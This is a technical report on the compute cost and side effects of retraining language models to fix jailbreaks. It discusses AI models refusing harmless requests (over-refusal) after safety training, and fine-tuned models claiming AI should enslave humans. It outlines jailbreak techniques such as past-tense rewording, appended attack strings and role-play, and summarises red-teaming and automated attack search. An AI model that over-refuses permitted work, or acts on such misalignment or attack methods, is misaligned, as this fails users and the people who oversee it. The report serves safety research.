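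Other researchers have tried different ways to reduce the computation needed for retraining. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* avoids most of the search for attacks by suppressing, during training, an internal signal that many attacks also suppress. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) shows that a model can learn to resist attacks that add a long string of text to the end of a request by training on shorter strings. For an attack string of length *M*, it can be enough to train on strings whose length grows only with √*M*, so an attack string 100 times longer requires training strings only 10 times longer. The proof covers a simplified kind of model, but experiments on real models fit the pattern.

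The most recent figures come from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares several methods on models trained to classify text, for instance to decide whether a film review is positive. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one training step took 3,750 trillion operations with R2D2 and 167 trillion with latent adversarial training, which makes the small changes deeper inside the model. Both methods update all the weights, so nearly all the difference must come from the search. R2D2 was also less effective here. A strong text attack fooled the model trained with it 58% of the time, compared with 2% for latent adversarial training, although R2D2 might have improved with more training.

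He and colleagues then cut the computation needed for the latent method by 29.6% on average. They searched for attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trained only a tiny set of added parameters instead of all the weights. However, the same attack then succeeded more often, 15% of the time. When they slimmed the copy too far, the attacks found on it no longer worked on the full model, and training against them gave little protection. The computation needed for the search can therefore be reduced only up to a point. Over two years, the largest savings have come from changing what the program searches through.

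### Does extra computing favour the attacker or the defender?

A developer could also spend more on adversarial training to try to make attacks too expensive. Howe and colleagues tested this approach on classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they generated 200 new attacks and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. In several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

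A little adversarial training helped a lot at first. In spam detection, an attack that used a millionth as much computation as pre-training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pre-training, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest model, that amount of training is roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or nine minutes on the GPU in the example above.

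Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same resistance, but each round took so much more computing that the total was higher. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computing used for training, the attacker needed more computing to keep the success rate at 2%, but less than twice as much. If the attacker's computing grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to double the amount the attacker needed.

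Defence could still succeed, because the developer retrains once to protect every user, while an attacker may have to spend computing power again on each new request, unless the jailbreak is universal. Larger models also reduced the attacker's advantage somewhat, and Howe and colleagues think the defender might eventually overtake the attacker if the trend continues. But most of their models were classifiers, and their strongest attack needed access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures attacks by the computing power they need, reports that the benefit of a larger model depends on the type of attack.

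Adding more of the same training to fix a jailbreak brings diminishing returns. The formula can't predict whether the trained model will resist new kinds of attack.

### A whole post-training run

A new post-training run costs far more than a patch. The clearest public figure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, post-training its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This covered an experimental first version, the preparation of training data and the final model, but not the base model DeepSeek started from. The total is about 500 times the 295 GPU-hours in the example.

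Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which needs many new answers before each update of the weights. Generating them is slow because the model produces one token at a time. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that even a small reinforcement learning experiment, on an 8-billion-parameter model, took 36 hours on four GPUs, or 144 GPU-hours. Model size alone doesn't reliably predict the cost. The largest adversarial training runs for a 3-billion-parameter model took 36 GPU-hours on faster chips, while those for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 160, because that model had a different task.

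The claim that a fix takes significant computing power is fair for a new post-training run but mostly wrong for a patch. However, developers seldom repeat post-training just to fix one jailbreak. If a developer was going to train a new model anyway, the fix adds only the cost of its own training examples, so counting the whole run as the cost of the fix would be misleading.

No developer of a leading commercial model seems to have published how much it spent to fix a jailbreak. DeepSeek's figure is more than a year old, and developers that train larger models with longer reinforcement learning runs probably spend much more.

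### Testing can cost more than training

Testing needs only forward passes, which take 2*ND* operations. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model tests it on 10 million tokens, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one GPU-hour. The real figure is higher because the model has to generate answers and a judge has to read them, but testing on a fixed set of questions still takes little compute.

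Looking for new attacks takes much more computing power, for the same reason as in adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues could train a model in under an hour, but they tested each one on only 40 harmful requests because the text attacks required so much computation. Their experiments used at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the most demanding test of one 3-billion-parameter model took about 24 hours on one GPU, two-thirds of the GPU-hours used for its adversarial training.

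Developers can also have a program invent new attack methods. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a system that designs attack programs, tries them on a target and improves the best ones over ten generations. One search took five days and 360 GPU-hours, which cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, plus about $10 to use a commercial model. A developer might want to repeat such a search for each candidate version.

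The figures below come from different chips and different tasks, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

| Job | Model size (parameters) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring lost refusals with one example | 7 billion | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training with numerical changes (CAT), calculated from its speed | 7 billion | About 0.7 |
| Patch fine-tune on 10 million tokens, worked example | 70 billion | About 3 |
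| One demanding robustness test | 3 billion | About 24 |
| Adversarial training with text attacks (R2D2) | 7 billion | More than 100 |
| Small reinforcement learning run | 8 billion | 144 |
| Patch with a 100-step attack search, worked example | 70 billion | About 295 |
| One automated search for new ways to attack | 7 to 8 billion | 360 |
| DeepSeek-R1's post-training | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | About 147,000 |

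### Staff time and delayed releases

For a patch, staff time probably costs more than computing. Suppose four engineers spend three weeks reproducing a jailbreak, preparing examples and checking the new model, and each costs the company $8,000 a week. Their time comes to $96,000, over a hundred times the $885 for training with an attack search. Even ten such training runs would cost less than a tenth as much as the staff. Outside testers and specialists in fields such as biology would cost extra.

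These figures are invented, and developers don't publish real ones. But they show why cheaper training algorithms may do little to reduce the cost of a patch. In this example, a method that cuts computing by 30% saves about $265, which is less than one engineer costs for a day.

Waiting can cost even more. If a company keeps 1,000 GPUs free for a week while its engineers decide whether to train again, it loses 168,000 GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek reported using for all of R1's post-training. In practice, the company would use the chips for other work, so the loss would be smaller.

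A postponed release also costs revenue. A company that expects a new model to bring in an extra $2 million a day loses or defers $28 million if a fix holds the model back for two weeks. Whether this counts as a cost of the fix depends on what else was holding up the release. A patch delays nothing if engineers finish it while other tests are still running, but it could delay the release by the full two weeks if they discover the day before launch that they need it.

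A separate classifier can avoid much of this expense, but it adds a small running cost to each request. Retraining also costs money for the businesses that have to check their products against the new snapshot, and the developer's accounts don't include that expense.

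## Why does training on one behaviour change others?

Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change its other behaviours, because they all share the same weights. Researchers have several explanations for how this happens, and most of their evidence comes from fairly small open models.

### Shared weights

Training scores each behaviour with a number called the loss, which falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly it would rise if each weight increased slightly. To lower the loss on a fix, the training program moves all the weights a small step against the gradient:

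θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η *g*<sub>fix</sub>.

Here θ is the list of weights, *g*<sub>fix</sub> is the gradient for the fix, and η sets the size of the step. Any other behaviour has its own loss and its own gradient, *g*<sub>other</sub>, at the same weights. After a small step on the fix, the other loss changes by about

Δ*L*<sub>other</sub> ≈ −η (*g*<sub>fix</sub> · *g*<sub>other</sub>).

The expression in brackets is a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results.

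For example, a model might have only two weights, with *g*<sub>fix</sub> = (3, 1), *g*<sub>other</sub> = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The dot product of *g*<sub>fix</sub> with itself is 9 + 1 = 10, so the fix's loss falls by 1.0. The dot product of the two gradients is −3 + 2 = −1, so the other loss rises by 0.1. The change in the first weight raises the other loss by 0.3, and the change in the second lowers it by only 0.2.

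Side effects can also be good. If the other gradient were (2, 1), the dot product would be 7 and the other loss would fall by 0.7. In a real model the gradients change after every step, so a developer can't use this formula to predict the result of a whole training run.

Such conflicts occur in real models. During fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same opposition between safety and harmful examples that helps explain the one-example repairs. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative dot products between the safety gradient and the gradient for a customer's task in a large fraction of training steps.

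Both papers are about customers who weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which is the reverse of fixing a jailbreak. But a dot product is the same in either order, so at any given point in training, and with the same η, a step towards refusal harms the customer's task as much as a step on that task harms refusal.

Gradient conflict is only part of the explanation. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. These did less damage than 100 random examples, but attacks on the resulting models still succeeded more than 52% of the time. The paper attributes the remaining damage to general drift away from the original model.

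The same algebra helps explain over-refusal. A question about how to kill a computer process is harmless but shares a word with violent requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied prompts like this in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each prompt, they calculated one gradient for the helpful answer and another for a refusal, although the training data contained only the helpful answer. The gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to the refusal gradient than to the helpful one.

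They measure the model's preference for refusing a prompt *x* as

*m* = log *p*(refusal | *x*) − log *p*(helpful answer | *x*).

After a step on harmful prompts, this preference changes by about

Δ*m* ≈ η (*g*<sub>refusal</sub> − *g*<sub>helpful</sub>) · *g*<sub>harmful</sub>.

With *g*<sub>harmful</sub> = (3, 1), *g*<sub>refusal</sub> = (2, 1), *g*<sub>helpful</sub> = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1, *m* rises by 0.1 × (7 + 1) = 0.8. Refusal becomes about 2.2 times as likely relative to the helpful answer, though no training example showed the model refusing that prompt. Gradients from harmful prompts also resemble one another, so their effects add up over many examples. Ordinary harmless prompts are less affected, because their gradients have little in common with those from harmful prompts.

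Two other papers found the same pattern in models' answers. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted over 90% of attacks after safety training, up from a lower share before, but models also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. This over-refusal appeared early in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models refuse a harmless query more often when its meaning is closer to phrases they have learned to associate with refusal.

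### Refusal as a shared feature

The gradients for refusing quite different requests might point in similar directions because the model uses one internal feature to refuse them all. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues looked for such a feature in the activations that a model computes while answering. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They called the resulting direction in activation space the refusal direction.

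*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) bases the claim in its title on experiments with chat models. Adding a particular direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing that direction made it answer many harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

If they were right, training could fix a jailbreak in two ways. It could make the jailbreak prompt activate the refusal direction, which would not affect other requests, or make the model more sensitive to that direction, which would increase refusals on every topic.

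*Minionese* (2026) describes two corrections to this claim, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, and questions too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With the safety direction removed, the model refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that it had non-safety reasons to decline.

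But adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, alongside more specialised ones. The single-direction account was too simple, but there is still good reason to expect refusal to spread between topics.

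These experiments changed activations by hand, whereas *C-ΔΘ* (2026) changes a small part of the weights to strengthen refusal in one category, which is closer to retraining. The open model Gemma-3-4B originally refused 54.5% of requests on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model arguably should refuse. Versions adjusted for a single category refused between 77% and 87% overall. The version adjusted for crime refused 60% of health prompts, up from 10%, and all legal prompts, up from 40%. The health and legal categories probably contained very few prompts, since all their reported rates are multiples of 10%.

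A developer might welcome some of this spread, because the benchmark contains requests the developer may want the model to refuse. The figures don't measure how many harmless requests the adjusted models would also refuse. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the overall refusal rate was already 88.6% and rose to at most 96.8%.

### How far the model moves from its old answers

Training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A natural way to predict this would be to measure how much the weights have changed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this works poorly, because the weights can change a lot without any forgetting, or very little with a good deal of it. They had more success with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's:

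KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) log [ π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*) ].

Here π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the old model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the new model. The formula measures how much less likely the new model is to give the old model's answers, averaged over those answers on a logarithmic scale. The result is zero if nothing has changed.

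Suppose the old model gives each of two answers 50% of the time. If the new model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If the new split is 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence over prompts from the new task, so a developer can measure it during training without a list of everything the old model could do.

They studied it most closely in a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve to the results and calculated *R*², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

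| Measure of change | *R*² in the toy problem |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between sets of answers | 0.80 |
| Weight change, with more important weights counting for more | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Plain sum of the changes in the weights | 0.34 |

For language models, the *R*² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71. In these experiments, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, then tested it on general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by fine-tuning on examples and some by reinforcement learning. Both methods could teach the new task, but the fine-tuned models lost other abilities as they improved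 at it, while the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of theirs.

The difference arises because fine-tuning trains the model on answers supplied by someone else, which may be unlike anything the model would write, while the reinforcement learning tested trains it on its own answers.

Suppose a model responds to a jailbreak prompt by complying 60% of the time, refusing briefly 30%, refusing with an explanation 9%, and refusing with one stock phrase 1%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any refusal tends to remove the compliance and keep the three kinds of refusal in proportion, at 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. Of all the ways to refuse every time, this one is closest to the old model, with a KL divergence of 0.92. Fine-tuning on examples that all use the stock phrase would give a divergence of 4.6. Both divergences are calculated in the opposite direction from the formula, as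 in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof for a simplified case.

They checked this explanation. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one also trained on its mistakes, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. In the toy problem, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the old model's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

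In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their measures of forgetting included two safety tests. Fine-tuning in smaller steps (a lower learning rate) reduced forgetting, but the model then didn't learn the new task as well, even with more training.

Neither team used refusal of a jailbreak as the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models or why a larger divergence disrupts old abilities. Reinforcement learning also needs some refusals to reward, so if the model complies with a jailbreak every time, the developer has to supply examples of refusals first.

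### Broad changes from narrow data

Some training data changes a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the data. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in February 2025. An expanded study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following January. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

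As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers called this wider change in behaviour emergent misalignment.

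Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on answers to harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with the user giving a reason for wanting it, such as teaching. None of these produced similar results. They therefore suspect that the model picks up the intent behind the examples as well as their content. A programmer who hides a flaw from a customer seems malicious, unlike one who writes a flawed program for a class.

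A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues argued that this narrow solution is harder to learn than the broad one, which is to behave badly in general. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which summarises their work, the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss, and the model's pre-training favours it. Intuitively, "behave badly" is a simpler rule than "behave badly, but only when writing code".

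In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution, in which a model learns to give risky financial advice without behaving worse elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on such advice with many different learning schedules, but no run learned it as well as the others while behaving clearly better elsewhere. They acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same solution, so a narrower one could still exist.

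Researchers still dispute both the cause and the size of the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), results depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, so the overall rate alone does not show how a model misbehaves.

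Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but it doesn't show that safety patches make models malicious. The misaligned models learned from examples of bad behaviour, whereas a jailbreak fix trains a model on refusals and other good behaviour.

A control experiment by Domingues and colleagues is more relevant to patches. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, and found almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Good behaviour may spread too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples that followed a written set of principles. The model became safer even in categories left out of the examples.

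### Training on refusals alone

The more likely side effect of refusal training is too much refusal. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda, while still answering factual questions about politics. They instructed the model to write refusals, checked them with a classifier, and then trained the model on them.

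Training the model only on refusals raised its refusal rate on manipulative political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. Although the training examples were all political, unsafe answers also fell from 26.26% to 0.14% across three general tests of harmful requests.

The same model then refused 74% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%. López-Ávila and colleagues call the result a "blunt refusal machine". The improvement in safety therefore can't be separated from a general tendency to refuse.

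This is strong evidence that the effects of narrow refusal training can spread to other behaviours, but it doesn't show what a typical patch does. The training set had about 40,000 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, while a developer would usually mix in ordinary requests. The main experiments also used only one modest-sized model.

### Countermeasures and their price

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its old answers. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and adds the divergence to the loss:

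*L*<sub>total</sub> = *L*<sub>fix</sub> + β × KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π).

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. The developer should calculate the penalty on harmless prompts, because on the jailbreak prompts it would reward the model for complying as before. The frozen model also has to process every text used to calculate the penalty, which adds about 2*ND* operations to the usual 6*ND*, or a third more computing for those texts.

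Chen, Razin and colleagues concluded that learning from the model's own answers matters more than the penalty in preventing forgetting. When they removed the penalty from reinforcement learning, the results barely changed in most of their tests. Fine-tuning gained much of the same benefit when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when it wrote them only once, before training. The developer therefore has to pay to generate text repeatedly, though less often than in full reinforcement learning.

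Another remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old behaviour into the new training. This makes training longer and protects only the kinds of request that the developer includes. The source of the answers also matters. In a comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% when the answers to harmless prompts came from outside sources and 5.2% when the model wrote them itself.

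They also trained on pairs of similar prompts, one manipulative and one harmless, and tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts (4.16% instead of 32.94%), but it also refused about 64 fewer manipulative ones (87.72% instead of 91.88%). The datasets they compared didn't match perfectly, so the pairs may not account for the whole change.

The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement that the model won't help from the model's reason, and finds that the statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals. Even a formulaic opening that doesn't refuse anything can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

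A developer can also restrict the update itself. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. The paper uses this to protect refusals while a customer fine-tunes a model, but the same formula can protect another behaviour during a fix:

*g*′<sub>fix</sub> = *g*<sub>fix</sub> − [ (*g*<sub>fix</sub> · *g*<sub>other</sub>) / ‖*g*<sub>other</sub>‖² ] *g*<sub>other</sub>.

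In the two-weight example, the new gradient is (2.8, 1.4). Its dot product with (−1, 2) is zero, so the other loss no longer rises, and the fix's loss falls by 0.98 instead of 1.0. A stronger conflict would slow the fix more. If the other gradient were (−3, 1), the fix's loss would fall by only 0.36, and the developer would need many more steps. The program also has to calculate a gradient for each behaviour it protects, and it can't protect a behaviour that nobody has measured.

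Chen and colleagues adapt this idea to over-refusal. They change only the gradients from harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, because weakening the gradients from harmful prompts could make the model less safe. They also add a second loss that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. They report up to 14% better results on over-refusal than the next best method, with safety slightly improved. However, the harmful examples can still push the model towards refusing the harmless lookalikes, and calculating a separate gradient for each training example takes extra computation.

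Another option is to change only some parts of the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the conflict between refusal and general ability separately for each attention head, a component that lets the model relate one part of a text to another. A developer could avoid changing the heads where the conflict is worst, but the fix may be weaker if those heads are also important for refusal.

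Stopping training early is cheaper than any of these methods, but researchers disagree about how well it works. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code had learned the task and were still aligned at step 8, but were misaligned by step 40. In harder cases, the developer had to stop at 75% to 87% of the possible progress on the task to avoid misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is reliable, because in their experiments the model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. Stopping a jailbreak fix at 80% of its possible progress might also leave the jailbreak working some of the time.

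If a side effect appears, the developer can try to train it away. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, even when the examples came from a different subject. *An Emergent Mirage* found equally quick repairs at first, but traced them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers matched the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again, so a developer would have to repeat its checks after every later update.

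## Does retraining stop the jailbreak, and what does it make worse?

Retraining can make a known jailbreak work much less often, but it has not always worked against other attacks. In most controlled experiments, it has also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Scores on general knowledge usually stay about the same, but some models have lost much of their reasoning ability or become worse at following instructions. Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

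### Repeated repairs to one family of models

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of fixing jailbreaks by repeated retraining. It describes a "break-fix" cycle for three small models with 3.8 billion to 14 billion parameters. In each round, the developers fine-tuned a model on a mix of safety examples and ordinary ones, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer the better of two answers. A separate red team attacked the model and reported the weaknesses it found, and the developers turned some of these into new examples for the next round.

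After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of prompts from the red team. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so this figure is a better measure of progress on known weaknesses than on new ones. In simulated attempts to talk the finished models out of their safety training, 11% to 12% of conversations still produced some harmful content, about the same as for Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

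A later model in the series, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The red team could still get violent, sexual and hateful content from it in all four languages by role-playing over several messages.

The finished Phi-3 models refused between 12.4% and 26.4% of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. Microsoft doesn't report the rate before the repairs, so we can't tell how much of this over-refusal the repairs caused. A model can evidently refuse most harmful requests without refusing this many safe ones. Llama 3 8B refused slightly more of the test's unsafe prompts than the largest Phi-3 model did (81.5% against 79%), but only 2.4% of the safe ones, against 12.4%.

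### Several fixes for the same jailbreak

A fairer test applies different fixes to the same model and measures the same things before and after. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) did this for a jailbreak that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense. Many models refuse the request in the present tense but answer the past-tense version, apparently because they treat it as a question about history.

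The researchers took 100 harmful requests, reworded each one 20 times, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the attack succeeded. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and over-refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that are hard for models to distinguish from harmful ones.

Two of the fixes were ordinary fine-tuning, similar to a patch fine-tune. In one, 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests and 95% were ordinary chat. In the other, 30% were refusals and 70% were ordinary chat.

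ASGuard first compares the model's internal computations when the attack succeeds and when it fails. This identifies a few attention heads that seem to be involved only when it succeeds. Switching those heads off in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, so they account for only part of the weakness.

Next, the researchers train a list of multipliers for each of these heads while the model's own weights stay fixed. If *H* is the head's output and *s* the list of multipliers, the model now uses

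*H*′ = *H* ⊙ *s*,

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Training adjusts *s* until the model refuses the jailbreak prompts. The researchers then fine-tune the model's weights on refusals with the multipliers still in place, and remove the multipliers at the end. Because the vulnerable pathway is damped during this training, the model should learn to refuse by some other route, and keep doing so after the multipliers are gone.

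| Model | Fix | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 51% | 12.9% | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 47% | 38.8% | 74.3 |
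| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 0% | 98.5% | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 0% | 89.0% | 43.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 0% | 94.9% | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ASGuard | 19% | 88.0% | 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | None | 28% | 43.5% | 60.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 57.9% | 59.0 |
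| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 8% | 91.8% | 58.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | ASGuard | 9% | 69.2% | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning on data with 30% refusals almost eliminated the jailbreak, but the models then refused at least 80% of the harmless prompts. Cutting the share to 5% reduced over-refusal but did not reliably stop the jailbreak. In Qwen, it barely affected the jailbreak, and over-refusal still tripled. In Gemma, it stopped the jailbreak completely but lowered the MMLU score by 29 points. Testing this method on one model was therefore a poor way to predict its effect on another.

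ASGuard cut the jailbreak's success rate by at least half and left general knowledge almost unchanged in all four models. It also increased over-refusal in every model, from 12.9% to 70.5% in Qwen. Park and colleagues say their method minimises over-refusal, which is fair only compared with the heavier fine-tuning.

They also tested five other fixes. Across all the methods and models, nine combinations brought the jailbreak's success rate below 10%, but all nine left the model refusing at least two-thirds of the harmless prompts. The best result among the other combinations came from using Representation Bending, which alters the model's internal representations, on Qwen. It reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 51% to 30% with no rise in over-refusal, though the model also refused slightly fewer openly toxic requests. In Llama, the same method raised over-refusal to 77.9%.

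These over-refusal rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult, so a model that refuses 70% of them may still answer nearly all everyday questions. The jailbreak figures could make retraining look more effective than it is, because the training and the main test used harmful requests from the same collection.

Park and colleagues also calculate an overall score by averaging the fall in jailbreak success and a rating for side effects. On Qwen, ASGuard scores 58.8 and the heavier fine-tuning scores 58.7. A developer who looked only at this score would see almost no difference between the two models, although one refuses 98.5% of the harmless prompts and the other 70.5%.

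### Automated searches for a better fix

A wider search might find a fix with fewer side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

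The agents worked on ten faults: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For jailbreaks, they retrained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Their tests disguised harmful requests with a string of added text, a role-play or a rewording.

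For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model resists 40% of attacks before training and 70% after, the method has closed half of the gap to full resistance: (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across the tests, so a method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

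On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For jailbreaks, that test used different attacks and graded the answers differently. The improvements carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with three tests: MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. They rejected a method only if it made the model's score on one of these tests worse by more than chance would plausibly explain. With 200 prompts in a test, a method could lower the score by 11 points and still pass.

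Scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but all ten selected methods made the model worse at following instructions. The jailbreak fix was among the five with the largest losses, between 9.5 and 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. A business whose product needs answers in an exact format would notice the difference.

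The researchers looked at over-refusal more closely in two larger searches, on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each search used 96 GPUs for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, including practical help with causing harm, without making the model refuse noticeably more harmless requests.

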